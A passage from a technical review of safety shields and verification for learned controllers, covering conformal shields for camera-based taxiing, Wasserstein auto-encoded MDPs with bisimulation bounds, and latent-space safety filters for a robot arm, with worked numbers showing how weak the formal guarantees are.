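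If the order of the scenarios is unknown, a more general rule applies. Suppose that each scenario has a failure probability of at most ε whenever the starting distribution meets a certain condition, and that the surviving aircraft meet the same condition at the end. Then k scenarios in any order have a failure probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright and dark periods, Watson and colleagues found a suitable condition with ε = 0.306. The bound is 52% for two periods and 84% for five. They warn against taking such figures literally because the aircraft models are so simple. The difference between bright and dark is more informative, but engineers can find such differences only if they know which condition to separate.

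### The conformal shield

A confusion matrix describes a network's average behaviour, but a shield has to react to the image the camera has just taken. Scarbro and colleagues therefore used conformal prediction, so the network returns a set of possible states for each image. In their tests, a simulated wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft, with the 15 states and three actions described earlier. They collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration.

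The shield is built and used as follows.

1. For each state s and action a, PRISM computes σ(s, a), the action's risk if all later choices are as safe as possible. The calculation looks five steps ahead.
2. If the state is known, the shield permits the action when σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is the highest risk the user accepts.
3. During the run, the network returns a set of states for each new image.
4. The shield permits an action only if it passes the test in step 2 for every state in the set.

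Suppose the set contains two states, "left, pointing straight" and "far left, pointing straight". A left turn might be acceptable in the first, but it leads off the taxiway in the second, so the shield blocks it. The aircraft may still be able to go straight or turn right.

Sometimes the shield permits no action, and the vehicle is stuck. Suppose the vehicle is certainly in the far-left band, but the set includes both a left and a right heading. If it points left, it has to turn right, but if it points right, another right turn would exceed the heading limit.

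This method requires calibration images with known states and a model of how the vehicle moves, but no model of the camera or the network's errors. With 15 states there are 32,767 possible non-empty sets, and the number doubles with each additional state. Scarbro and colleagues therefore suggest computing the permitted actions only for sets that occur.

### What the theorem guarantees

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of a whole run, which they call Theorem 1. If a vehicle takes only permitted actions, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

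1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The theorem assumes that the shield always receives the true state, so it does not cover the conformal shield. It also assumes that the starting state has a permitted action and that the vehicle never gets stuck.

The proof tracks the probability that the vehicle is in a state with at least one permitted action, which is 1 at the start. After a permitted action, the vehicle can still stay safe with probability at least 1 − λ, so its next state is not unsafe with at least that probability. Because the vehicle never gets stuck, every state that is not unsafe has a permitted action. Each step therefore multiplies the tracked probability by at least 1 − λ.

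| Risk accepted per action (λ) | Bound for 5 steps | Bound for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.99998 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

A limit of 10% per action thus guarantees almost nothing over 30 steps, and even a limit of 1% allows a risk of 26%. The experiments used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the theorem would be of little use over 30 steps even with perfect perception.

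The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, a state may have one safe action and one that leads to failure with probability λ. The shield permits the risky action because the vehicle could act safely afterwards. A controller that chooses the risky action every time reaches the bound exactly. Looking further ahead does not help, because the calculation always assumes that later choices are safe.

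For the conformal shield, Scarbro and colleagues wanted a more modest, local guarantee:

P(σ(s, a) ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α

A permitted action should be acceptable in the true state with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate chosen for conformal prediction. Even this guarantee would assume that perception is perfect after the current step.

They did not establish the local guarantee because, as described earlier, their calibration data do not match the states that a shielded vehicle visits. Suppose the 15 states are equally common in the calibration data, and the sets always contain the truth in 14 of them but only 25% of the time in the other one. Average coverage is then 95%. If the shielded vehicle spends a fifth of its time in that one state, coverage drops to 85%.

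### Failing or getting stuck

To measure the risk, the team built a confusion matrix of how often each set appears in each true state, and passed the resulting model to PRISM. They tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and runs of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they modelled a shield that uses only the network's single best estimate. That shield always permits at least one action, so the vehicle never gets stuck.

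The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure. Higher coverage reduced it further, but the sets became larger and the vehicle got stuck more often. The vehicle was more likely than the comparison vehicle to complete its run at 95% coverage, but less likely at 99% and 99.5% because it got stuck so often.

A lower λ had a similar effect because fewer actions passed the test. At 95% coverage, lowering λ reduced failures and only slightly increased the probability of getting stuck.

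Part of the reduction in failures arises because the model ends a run when the vehicle gets stuck, so the vehicle cannot fail later in that run. A shield that blocked every action at the first step would therefore have a failure rate of zero. Whether a stuck vehicle is safe depends on what it does next. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and call the pilot, but an aircraft about to land cannot stop in the air. Scarbro and colleagues mention stopping, taking another image and alerting an operator as possible responses, but do not model them.

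Vehicles can get stuck even with perfect perception. As in the braking example, a shield may permit an action that leads towards a danger just beyond its horizon, and one step later there may be no acceptable action left. The team constructed an example in which a vehicle that obeys the shield is almost certain to get stuck. Either a longer look-ahead or a different λ would fix that example, but there is no general limit on the probability of getting stuck.

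### Using earlier images

The conformal shield processes each image separately. In the robot's model, a vehicle in the centre band needs at least two steps to reach an outermost band. If the shield also used the information that the vehicle was in the centre band one step earlier, it could rule out the outermost bands even if the new image seemed to allow them.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) can use this information because it extends an ordinary MDP with the probability of each observation in each state. The controller keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each action and observation. A POMDP shield then determines which actions are acceptable for the current belief.

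Scarbro and colleagues give three reasons for not using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). First, engineers would have to model which images the camera produces in each state, although one earlier method needs only a list of the possible observations, without their probabilities. Second, many real controllers do not compute beliefs. Third, the existing POMDP shields they discuss aim for a violation probability of zero over an unlimited run, whereas a taxiing vehicle with a small risk at every step will often fail eventually. A later paper, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), uses POMDPs with probability ranges instead of exact values.

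## A learned discrete state that a model checker can read

For the finite models in the taxiing studies, engineers chose the states by hand, such as five position bands and three heading bands. They had to know which quantities matter for safety and where to divide the bands. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) instead train a neural network to learn the states from recorded runs of an agent. The result is a finite MDP whose states are strings of bits. A model checker can then compute how likely the agent is to fail in this MDP, even without equations for the environment.

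### From a trained agent to a finite model

The method starts with an agent that has already learned its task. In the cart-and-pole task CartPole, the agent's input consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the speed of the pole's tip. These can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot go through them one by one. The method trains several components together:

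- an encoder φ, which turns a state s into a code φ(s) of nine bits, so that there are 2⁹ = 512 possible codes
- a transition rule P̄, which gives the probability of each next code, given the present code and an action
- a reward rule R̄, which predicts the reward
- a policy, which chooses an action from the code alone
- a decoder, which reconstructs the four numbers from the code and serves only for training

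If the original actions are continuous, such as the engine power of a simulated moon lander, the method also replaces them with a few discrete actions.

The new policy learns to imitate the original agent. This is called distillation, and it is similar to the copying of the large image generator in the taxiing study. All guarantees apply to the distilled policy, so that policy has to control the machine. The distilled policy must behave the same way in any two states that share a code, while the original agent might not.

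Training minimises a sum of errors. One is the decoder's error in reconstructing states and actions, and another is the finite model's error in predicting rewards and next codes. A third is the Wasserstein distance between the transitions that the original agent produces in the environment and those that the distilled policy produces in the finite model. Turning one probability distribution into another means moving probability, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance it moves.

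An earlier version of the method, the VAE-MDP, often failed to learn useful codes. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) trained it with a variational autoencoder, a common network for compressing data. Without countermeasures, such a network can assign the same code to every state. That code is perfectly predictable, so good predictions alone do not show that the code contains any information. The 2021 version avoided this with a long first training phase that spread the states over the codes. The Wasserstein version does not need that phase and distils policies up to ten times faster.

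The earlier version also predicted each bit of the next code independently, which can produce impossible states. Suppose the next state is either the goal or unsafe, each with probability 1/2, and one bit stands for "goal" and another for "unsafe". A model that treats the bits as independent gives probability 1/4 to a state that is both the goal and unsafe, and 1/4 to a state that is neither. The Wasserstein version predicts the bits in sequence, each one given those before it, so it can learn that exactly one of these two bits is 1.

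### When two states count as the same

With only 512 codes, many different states must share one. Bisimulation defines when this loses nothing that matters. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels, give the same reward for each action, and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. In symbols, s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if

ℓ(s₁) = ℓ(s₂)

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

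P(T | s₁, a) = P(T | s₂, a)

for every action a and every class T of bisimilar states. Here ℓ gives the labels of a state, R the reward, and P the probability of moving into T.

For example, suppose an aircraft taxis along an endless straight runway and the only label is "off the runway". Two states with the same crosstrack position and heading error are bisimilar even if the aircraft has travelled 100 metres in one and 200 in the other, provided the rewards do not depend on the distance travelled. A code can therefore leave out that distance without affecting any safety calculation.

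Exact bisimilarity is too strict for most pairs of states. An aircraft 1.00 metres from the centreline and one 1.01 metres from it will behave almost alike, but their probabilities of leaving the runway may differ slightly. Delgrange and colleagues therefore use a bisimulation distance, written d̃. This is the most that two states can differ in the value of any property in a broad family, including the probability of reaching a given label. The distance is 0 if the states are bisimilar. It can also compare states from two different models, such as a physical state and its code.

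These values are discounted, so an event t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, an event 100 steps ahead has a weight of 0.37, and one 200 steps ahead has a weight of 0.13.

### Two losses and a bound

Nobody can compute the bisimulation distance directly when the environment is unknown. The method bounds it with two quantities that runs of the distilled policy can provide. The reward loss is the average error in the predicted reward:

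L_R = E |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

The transition loss compares two ways of getting the next code. One lets the environment take a step from s and then encodes the result. The other encodes s first and lets the finite model take the step:

L_P = E D(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

For a finite set of codes, D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If the environment leads to one code with 90% probability and another with 10%, and the model predicts 70% and 30%, D is 0.2. Both averages are over the states the distilled policy visits in the long run in the real environment.

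The central result is a bound on the average distance between a state and its code:

E d̃(s, φ(s)) ≤ (L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ)

The division by 1 − γ arises because the model can go wrong at every step, and the weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The proof also assumes that runs keep restarting, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The transition loss, L_P, still depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. The method in the 2021 paper gets around this by recording which code actually came next and how much probability the model had given it. One minus the average of these probabilities estimates an upper bound on L_P. If a fair coin flip determines the next code and the model gives each outcome probability 0.5, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. If the environment is deterministic, the bound equals the true loss. About 22,000 independent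 samples are enough to estimate both the reward loss and this bound to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

### Bits reserved for the labels

The bound requires every state to have the same labels as its code. If a state is unsafe but its code is labelled safe, the distance between them is 1, the largest possible value, however well the model predicts everything else.

Delgrange and colleagues guarantee that labels match by reserving one bit of the code for each label and copying the true label into it. The encoder produces only the remaining bits. In CartPole, three of the nine bits are the labels "unsafe cart position", "unsafe pole angle" and "reset", which marks the end of a run. The encoder fills the other six, so each combination of labels has 64 possible codes.

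The label bits are therefore an interpretable, error-free part of the latent state, while the six learned bits have no assigned meaning. The model checker can work with both because safety properties are written only in terms of labels. It needs the learned bits to predict how the labels will change, but nobody has to interpret them.

The engineers write the labeling function by hand. In CartPole, the pole's angle is unsafe at 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) or more. The simulator supplies the angle as a number, so computing the label takes a single comparison.

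A camera image contains no such number. The simulator could still supply labels during training, but the distilled policy also needs them during operation, because it chooses actions from the complete code. On a runway, a separate position sensor could provide the label "off the runway", but the safety property would then depend on that sensor instead of the camera. A second network could instead predict the label from the image, but its mistakes would violate the assumption behind the bound.

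TaxiNet made large mistakes of this kind, placing 24% of the images from the far-right band in the centre band. Even a much better label network, wrong in only 1% of steps, would be a problem over long runs, because the same accumulation of errors can add as much as 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 to the bound. Some labels also depend on facts that a single image doesn't show. For example, the moon lander's label "lands rapidly" requires its speed.

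The 2021 paper states that it assumes a known labelling function. The 2023 paper mentions that images are a harder kind of input and might require adjusting the measure of reconstruction error, but its experiments don't use images.

### Five control tasks

The experiments cover five standard simulated tasks, each with two to eight physical numbers as input. Two of them are CartPole and the hill-climbing task MountainCar. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing the tip of a two-link arm up to a given height. In Pendulum, it has to swing a rod upright and hold it there, and in LunarLander it has to land a spacecraft.

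| Task | Input numbers | Latent states | Label bits / all bits | L_R | L_P | Calculated failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 3 / 9 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 4 / 10 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 8 / 13 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 7 / 14 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 5 / 13 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 0.035 |

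A CartPole run fails if it enters an unsafe position or angle. A MountainCar or Acrobot run fails if it ends without reaching the goal, a LunarLander run fails if it ends without a safe landing, and a Pendulum run fails if it ends outside the safe region.

To compute the last column, the team used value iteration, a standard algorithm for MDPs. It gives failure codes the value 1 and codes where a run has ended without failure the value 0. For every other code c, it repeatedly computes

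V(c) = γ × Σ P̄(c′ | c) V(c′)

where the sum runs over all possible next codes c′ under the distilled policy. This resembles the backward search in the taxiing proof, except that each successor counts in proportion to its probability.

The results are discounted, so they are not ordinary failure probabilities. LunarLander's 0.070 would mean a failure probability of 19% if all failures came at step 100, and 52% if they came at step 200. Setting γ = 1 would give the ordinary probability, but computing the bound would then require dividing by zero.

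The distilled policies performed about as well as the original agents, and sometimes better. Delgrange and colleagues had more difficulty with agents that react strongly to small changes in their input, such as those trained in robotics simulations.

### The bound with real numbers

Using the unrounded losses, the bound for CartPole is

(0.0050 + 0.99 × 0.3996) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 40

and for LunarLander

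(0.0207 + 0.99 × 0.1314) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 15

The other three are about 39 for MountainCar, 56 for Pendulum and 68 for Acrobot.

The bounds of 15 and 40 exclude nothing, because the distance they limit can never exceed 1. Delgrange and colleagues scale rewards to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so two rewards differ by at most 1. The 2021 paper weights the present reward difference by 1 − γ and the future by γ. These weights add up to 1, which keeps the distance at or below 1. A second version, based only on labels, also has a maximum of 1.

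The reward term is not the cause. For the discounted probability of an event such as a crash, Delgrange and colleagues prove a separate bound that contains only the transition loss:

γL_P / (1 − γ)

This gives bounds of 39.6 for CartPole and 13.0 for LunarLander, although two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Under the theorem, CartPole's true failure value could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, even though the calculated value is 0.032.

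At γ = 0.99, the transition loss would have to fall below 0.0101 for this bound to exclude anything. The measured losses are between 13 and 64 times as large. Guaranteeing a failure value to within 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001. Estimating a loss that precisely would take over 200 million samples, because the bound multiplies any error in the estimate by 99.

A smaller γ tightens the bound but shortens the period it covers. With γ = 0.5 and the same losses, CartPole's bound is 0.41, but an event ten steps ahead has a weight of only 0.001, so the guarantee covers little more than the next few steps.

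The finite models may still be right about failures despite their large losses. CartPole's equations of motion contain no randomness, so each exact state and action lead to a single next code, but the model predicts the next code from the present code rather than the exact state. Suppose a code covers pole angles from 0 to 2 degrees, and half of these states move to a neighbouring code while the other half stay. The best possible prediction is 50% for each outcome. This matches the frequencies exactly but differs by 0.5 from what each individual state does, so L_P is 0.5. Such differences may cancel out over a run, but the bound adds them up without allowing for cancellation.

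The code has to be simple enough to predict and detailed enough for control. Coarser codes would often be easier to predict because they change less frequently. But the distilled policy receives only the code, and it cannot balance a pole if the code does not show which way the pole is leaning.

Some direct evidence indicates that the models are better than the bounds suggest. Delgrange and colleagues compared the average discounted return (the sum of discounted rewards from the start of a run) in the real environment and the finite model. The difference was 0.04 for LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. With rewards scaled as described, returns can differ by up to 100. But a model can predict the average return well and still give the wrong probability for a rare crash, because the crash hardly affects the average. The published results do not include observed failure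 rates to compare with the calculated values.

Even a small bound would be weak evidence about rare states, because it limits only an average over the states the agent visits. If the agent spends one step in a thousand close to a crash, the code could be completely wrong there and add only 0.001 to the average. A second theorem covers individual pairs of states that share a code. It multiplies the original bound by

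1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)

where ξ is the share of time that the agent spends in a state. For two states that each take up a thousandth of the time, the factor is 2,000. The better an agent avoids danger, the less this theorem guarantees about the states just before an accident.

For the five tasks, the calculated failure values are correct for the finite models, up to the numerical accuracy of value iteration. The evidence that the models match the simulated tasks comes from comparing returns, because the theorem gives no useful bound at γ = 0.99.

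### From physical numbers to game images

The theory assumes that the agent observes the full state. This is reasonable for CartPole's four numbers but not for a single camera frame. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) extends this line of work to partially observable environments, using a learned latent model to update a belief like the one in the POMDP shields described earlier.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) applied the finite models to a task with images. Its method suits large environments made up of rooms, such as a warehouse where a robot delivers packages among moving forklifts. The engineers supply a map of how the rooms connect, but no model of what happens inside them.

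1. **Learn to cross a room.** For each direction, an agent learns to leave a room on that side without coming to harm. It learns its policy directly on the codes, at the same time as the encoder and the transition rule, so there is no original agent to distil.
2. **Calculate the chances.** The finite model gives the discounted probability that the agent leaves through the intended exit.
3. **Plan on the map.** These probabilities become the transition probabilities of a much smaller MDP, whose states only record which room the agent has entered and from where. A planning algorithm then chooses the best exit from each room.

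Delgrange and colleagues prove that guarantees for individual rooms carry over to the whole route. This requires training to cover the states the agent will meet on the route, and the model to also predict the states in which the agent enters each room. The proof again assumes that codes preserve the labels, which here mark the states the agent should reach and those it must avoid.

They also derive a bound for the start of a run, which matters more to a user than an average over all visited states:

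|V − V̄| ≤ L_P / (ξ_reset × (1 − γ))

V and V̄ are the values in the environment and in the finite model. ξ_reset is the share of steps at which a run restarts, so 1/ξ_reset is the average run length. With CartPole's loss of 0.4 and runs of 200 steps, the bound would be 8,000, which is even further from useful than the average.

One test environment was an eight-room map in the video game *Doom*, where adversaries chase and attack the agent. The agent receives a single frame of the game, along with its velocity, direction and health as separate numbers, so it does not have to get all the information about its own state from the image. The other was a grid world, where the agent receives a map of the objects in each cell.

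The transition losses for the four directions were between 0.32 and 0.48 in *Doom* and between 0.48 and 0.78 in the grid world. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the average difference in value is therefore between 32 and 48 for *Doom* and between 48 and 77 for the grid world. Both ranges are higher than the bound of 13.0 for LunarLander, and all of these bounds are too large to rule out any possible difference in value.

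The team also compared the predicted value of the whole route with the value observed in 30 runs. They kept the learned models and policies unchanged as they added adversaries and, in the grid world, rooms.

| Environment | Adversaries | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Doom*, 8 rooms | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| *Doom*, 8 rooms | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
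| *Doom*, 8 rooms | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

In *Doom*, the predictions were close to the observed values even though the bounds were uninformative. In the first row, discounting turns a success rate of 89% into a value of 0.234.

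In the grid world, the predictions were too high in every case, by a factor of almost 2 in the smallest and more than 700 in the largest. The discounted values in the last column are the appropriate comparison because the predictions are also discounted. Delgrange and colleagues instead call the predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the discounted values and the undiscounted success rates.

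Much of the error may be in how long successful runs take. With nine rooms and three lives, a success rate of 70% and a discounted value of 0.010 imply that successful runs took roughly 420 steps, if they were all about equally long. At the same success rate, a value of 0.434 would imply about 48 steps. A user could not have known from the predictions and bounds alone that the model was accurate for *Doom* and wrong by a factor of 43 here.

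## A robot arm guarded inside a learned world model

The finite models of Delgrange and colleagues rely on labels such as "unsafe pole angle", which a program can compute from a single number. No single number shows whether a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets is about to spill them. That depends on the shape of the soft bag and the position of every sweet in it, and nobody has equations for how these change. But anyone can see in a photograph whether sweets have fallen onto the table, so researchers label recorded images as safe or failed, train a network to recognise failures from latent states, and use a world model to predict which actions lead to failure.

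### Checking imagined futures

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced this idea as latent shielding. It added an output to Dreamer's world model that predicts whether a latent state violates the safety property. Before each action, the shield uses the world model to generate several possible futures that begin with that action and continue with the agent's own choices. If too many of these futures contain a violation, the shield tries the other actions in turn, and if none passes, it picks one at random.

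In one test, an agent received 64 × 64 colour images of a grid world and had to reach targets without entering red squares. In grids whose layout varied, the trained agent with the shield entered a red square 4.5 times per 500-step episode, compared with 33.7 times for an agent without a shield. The shield generated 20 futures of only two steps each. It prevented few violations during training (14,018 occurred, compared with 15,309 without it), partly because the network has to be trained on violations before it can detect them. There were no violations with a shield that looked ahead by running the game's own program.

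He and colleagues prove nothing about the real environment and acknowledge that their method loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recovered part of them. They prove that a shield can estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, from

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

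imagined futures. The theorem assumes that in every state, the world model's probabilities for the next state are within ε/n of the true ones in total variation distance.

The experiments used 512 futures, ε = 0.09 and a look-ahead of 30 steps. The shield permitted an action only if at least 99% of the futures were safe, which was meant to keep the true risk below 10%. With these numbers, the formula gives a confidence of about 75%, and the world model's error must not exceed 0.003 in any state. This limit is very demanding, given that the finite models for CartPole and the other control tasks had average transition losses between 0.13 and 0.65.

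Goodall and Belardinelli show that training DreamerV3 reduces an upper bound on this error, but they do not show that the error becomes small enough. Their argument also assumes that the latent state retains everything that past images and actions reveal about the true state. The world model generates only the first 15 steps, and another network estimates the danger beyond them.

They tested the shield on five Atari games, with one training run per game and labels from the game's internal state. Violations during training fell in all five, from 427,476 to 10,936 in *Kung-Fu Master* but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in *Enduro*.

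### Failed states and doomed states

Both of these shields estimate what will happen if the agent carries on as usual. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead determines whether any sequence of actions can still prevent a failure. It starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative if the system has already failed and positive otherwise. The safety value is then

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

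where f(s, a) is the next state. V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the controller always chooses the best action.

In the braking example, ℓ can be the distance to the obstacle in metres, with negative numbers for a car that has gone past it. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so V is the distance minus 10. At 9 metres, ℓ is 9 but V is −1. The car has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. At 14 metres, V is 4, so the car can still stop, but one more control period at the same speed would make V negative. A filter based on V therefore brakes at 14 metres, like the shield worked out by hand.

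Engineers usually compute V on a grid of states, which limits the method to a few state variables. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) applied the same equation to the latent states of a world model. Their latent safety filter has four parts.

1. **World model.** It learns from recorded images and actions.
2. **Failure classifier.** People or a simulator label the recorded observations in which a failure is visible. A small network ℓ(z) learns to output positive numbers for latent states from safe observations and negative numbers for those from failures.
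3. **Safety value and safe policy.** Reinforcement learning approximates V(z) and trains a policy that keeps V as high as possible. The world model serves as the simulator, so this step causes no real accidents.
4. **Switch.** At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If its V is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safe policy takes over.

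The threshold is zero in theory, but the team used 0.3 on the real arm and 0.4 in simulation to allow for errors in V.

A grid would be hopeless here, because the latent state has 544 numbers in the smallest test and 98,304 on the real arm. The team therefore used reinforcement learning to solve a discounted version of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E V(z′) }

E is the average over the possible next latent states z′ that the world model predicts. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which ensures that the equation has exactly one solution. Because the equation takes a minimum, a single failure determines the value of the whole run. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards, so later successes can outweigh a failure.

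### A simulated car with a known answer

The first test used a simulated car that drives at 1 metre per second and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. The car can go straight or turn left or right at a fixed rate. It has only three state variables (two for position and one for heading), so the team could compute the exact V on a grid and compare the learned V with it.

The world model learned from 2,000 runs with random actions. Its inputs were a 128 × 128 overhead image and the heading as a number. Because the speed is constant, these inputs contain the whole state. For comparison, the team trained a second filter in the same way on the true state. The percentages below are shares of all states.

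| Filter's input | Safe, judged safe | Unsafe, judged safe | Safe, judged unsafe | Unsafe, judged unsafe | F1 score | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 77.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 20.9% | 0.987 | 246 of 250 |
| Image and heading | 75.9% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21.7% | 0.984 | 240 of 250 |

The F1 score combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct with the share of safe states that receive one. The two filters have almost the same score but make different errors. The image-based filter labels about 1.4% of the unsafe states safe, compared with 5% for the other, but it more often labels safe states unsafe. The last column gives results for the safe policy alone, run from 250 starts at which the exact solution can avoid the obstacle. The image-based policy crashed from ten of them.

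The team also trained a world model on runs without any right turns. The resulting filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. The missing data made this filter more cautious, but missing data can also make a filter less cautious.

### Blocks on a cluttered table

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule about distances could not express the safety property. DreamerV3 had already trained the task policy with a penalty for every toppled block.

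In one recorded run, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks had just begun to tip. The classifier ℓ detected the failure only in the last image, at step 28, when the blocks were lying on the table.

Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of a violation and blocks an action if the risk is above a limit. Both filters used the same world model and classifier, and each method had 50 runs.

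| Filter | Block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 and left no run unfinished. With so few runs, part of the difference could be due to chance. A 20% failure rate is also far from what a proof would guarantee.

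### An open bag of sweets

The third test used a real arm, a Franka Research 3, which had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Two cameras took 15 images per second. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the bag safely and 150 in which the sweets spilled. The team labelled the images by hand.

The team wanted a task policy that reliably makes mistakes, so they trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. The opening had been sealed from the inside, so nothing fell out and the policy could not learn that this grip causes spills. With open bags, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four runs spilled a single sweet, and the fourth run spilled 24% of the bag's contents.

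A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. The filter therefore did not hinder a good policy. With a person steering the arm, the filter stopped a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed sideways movements and did not interfere when the person held the bag by its open end.

The team then replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using bags that were not in the world model's training data. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and have different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised them as bags of sweets, but that the learned dynamics did not apply to them. If so, the latent state was enough to identify the object but not to predict its behaviour.

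### Why the learned value is not a sound bound

A sound filter would need a V that never exceeds the true safety value. Such a filter could be too cautious, but it would never permit an action that makes failure unavoidable. But reinforcement learning fits V as closely as it can on average, so V is too high in some states and too low in others. The learned V for the simulated car, for example, was positive in some states where a crash was already unavoidable.

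Even a perfect solution of the equation would describe only the world model, and Nakamura and colleagues write that it would offer an assurance "only with respect to the data" behind that model and the failure classifier. In practice they claim no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function all contain errors and nobody has worked out how these errors combine. The classifier also detects only failures that people can see in the images, so it misses hazards that the camera cannot record.

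The equation itself introduces two further weaknesses. Suppose that ℓ is 1 for every safe state and −1 for every failed one. The discounted value of a state in which failure is unavoidable but k steps away is

1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.99, this is positive if the failure is at least 69 steps away, or 4.6 seconds at 15 steps per second. The filter would then treat the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. Raising the threshold to 0.3 extends the warning to about 7 seconds but does not remove the problem.

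Averaging over next states can also hide a danger. If an action has a 10% chance of leading to a value of −1 and otherwise leads to a value of 1, the average is 0.8, far above the threshold. The world model for the real arm predicts only one next latent state, so it cannot represent the bad outcome as a separate possibility.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area in the training recordings. When the world model predicted a drive into this area, the car in the predicted images suddenly jumped to a safe place. A filter based on such predictions would let the car drive in.

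Their solution adds an uncertainty u to the latent state. Several networks, trained from different starting points on the same data, each predict the next latent state. In familiar situations their predictions are similar, and in unfamiliar ones they diverge. The calculation of u separates this disagreement from randomness that all the networks expect. The new margin function is

ℓ(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

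where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u is above the threshold ε. The rest of the method stays the same, so the safe policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε. In a test with the simulated car, the filter built with the calibrated threshold recognised 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

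In the main simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. In 1,000 runs for each method, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent safety filter and 20% with the new one. Unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%.

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms. In most new runs that resemble the recordings, only a small share of predictions will exceed ε. The guarantee does not limit how many dangerous predictions stay below ε. Seo and colleagues state that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation, and that the guarantee applies only to this component, not to the whole filter. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state.

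### Specifying a failure with a picture

The filters so far have a fixed safety property, and changing it means training a new V. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, lets the user specify a failure at run time with an image of it. For example, the user can provide an image of chocolates in one corner of a table to keep an arm with a brush from sweeping anything into that corner.

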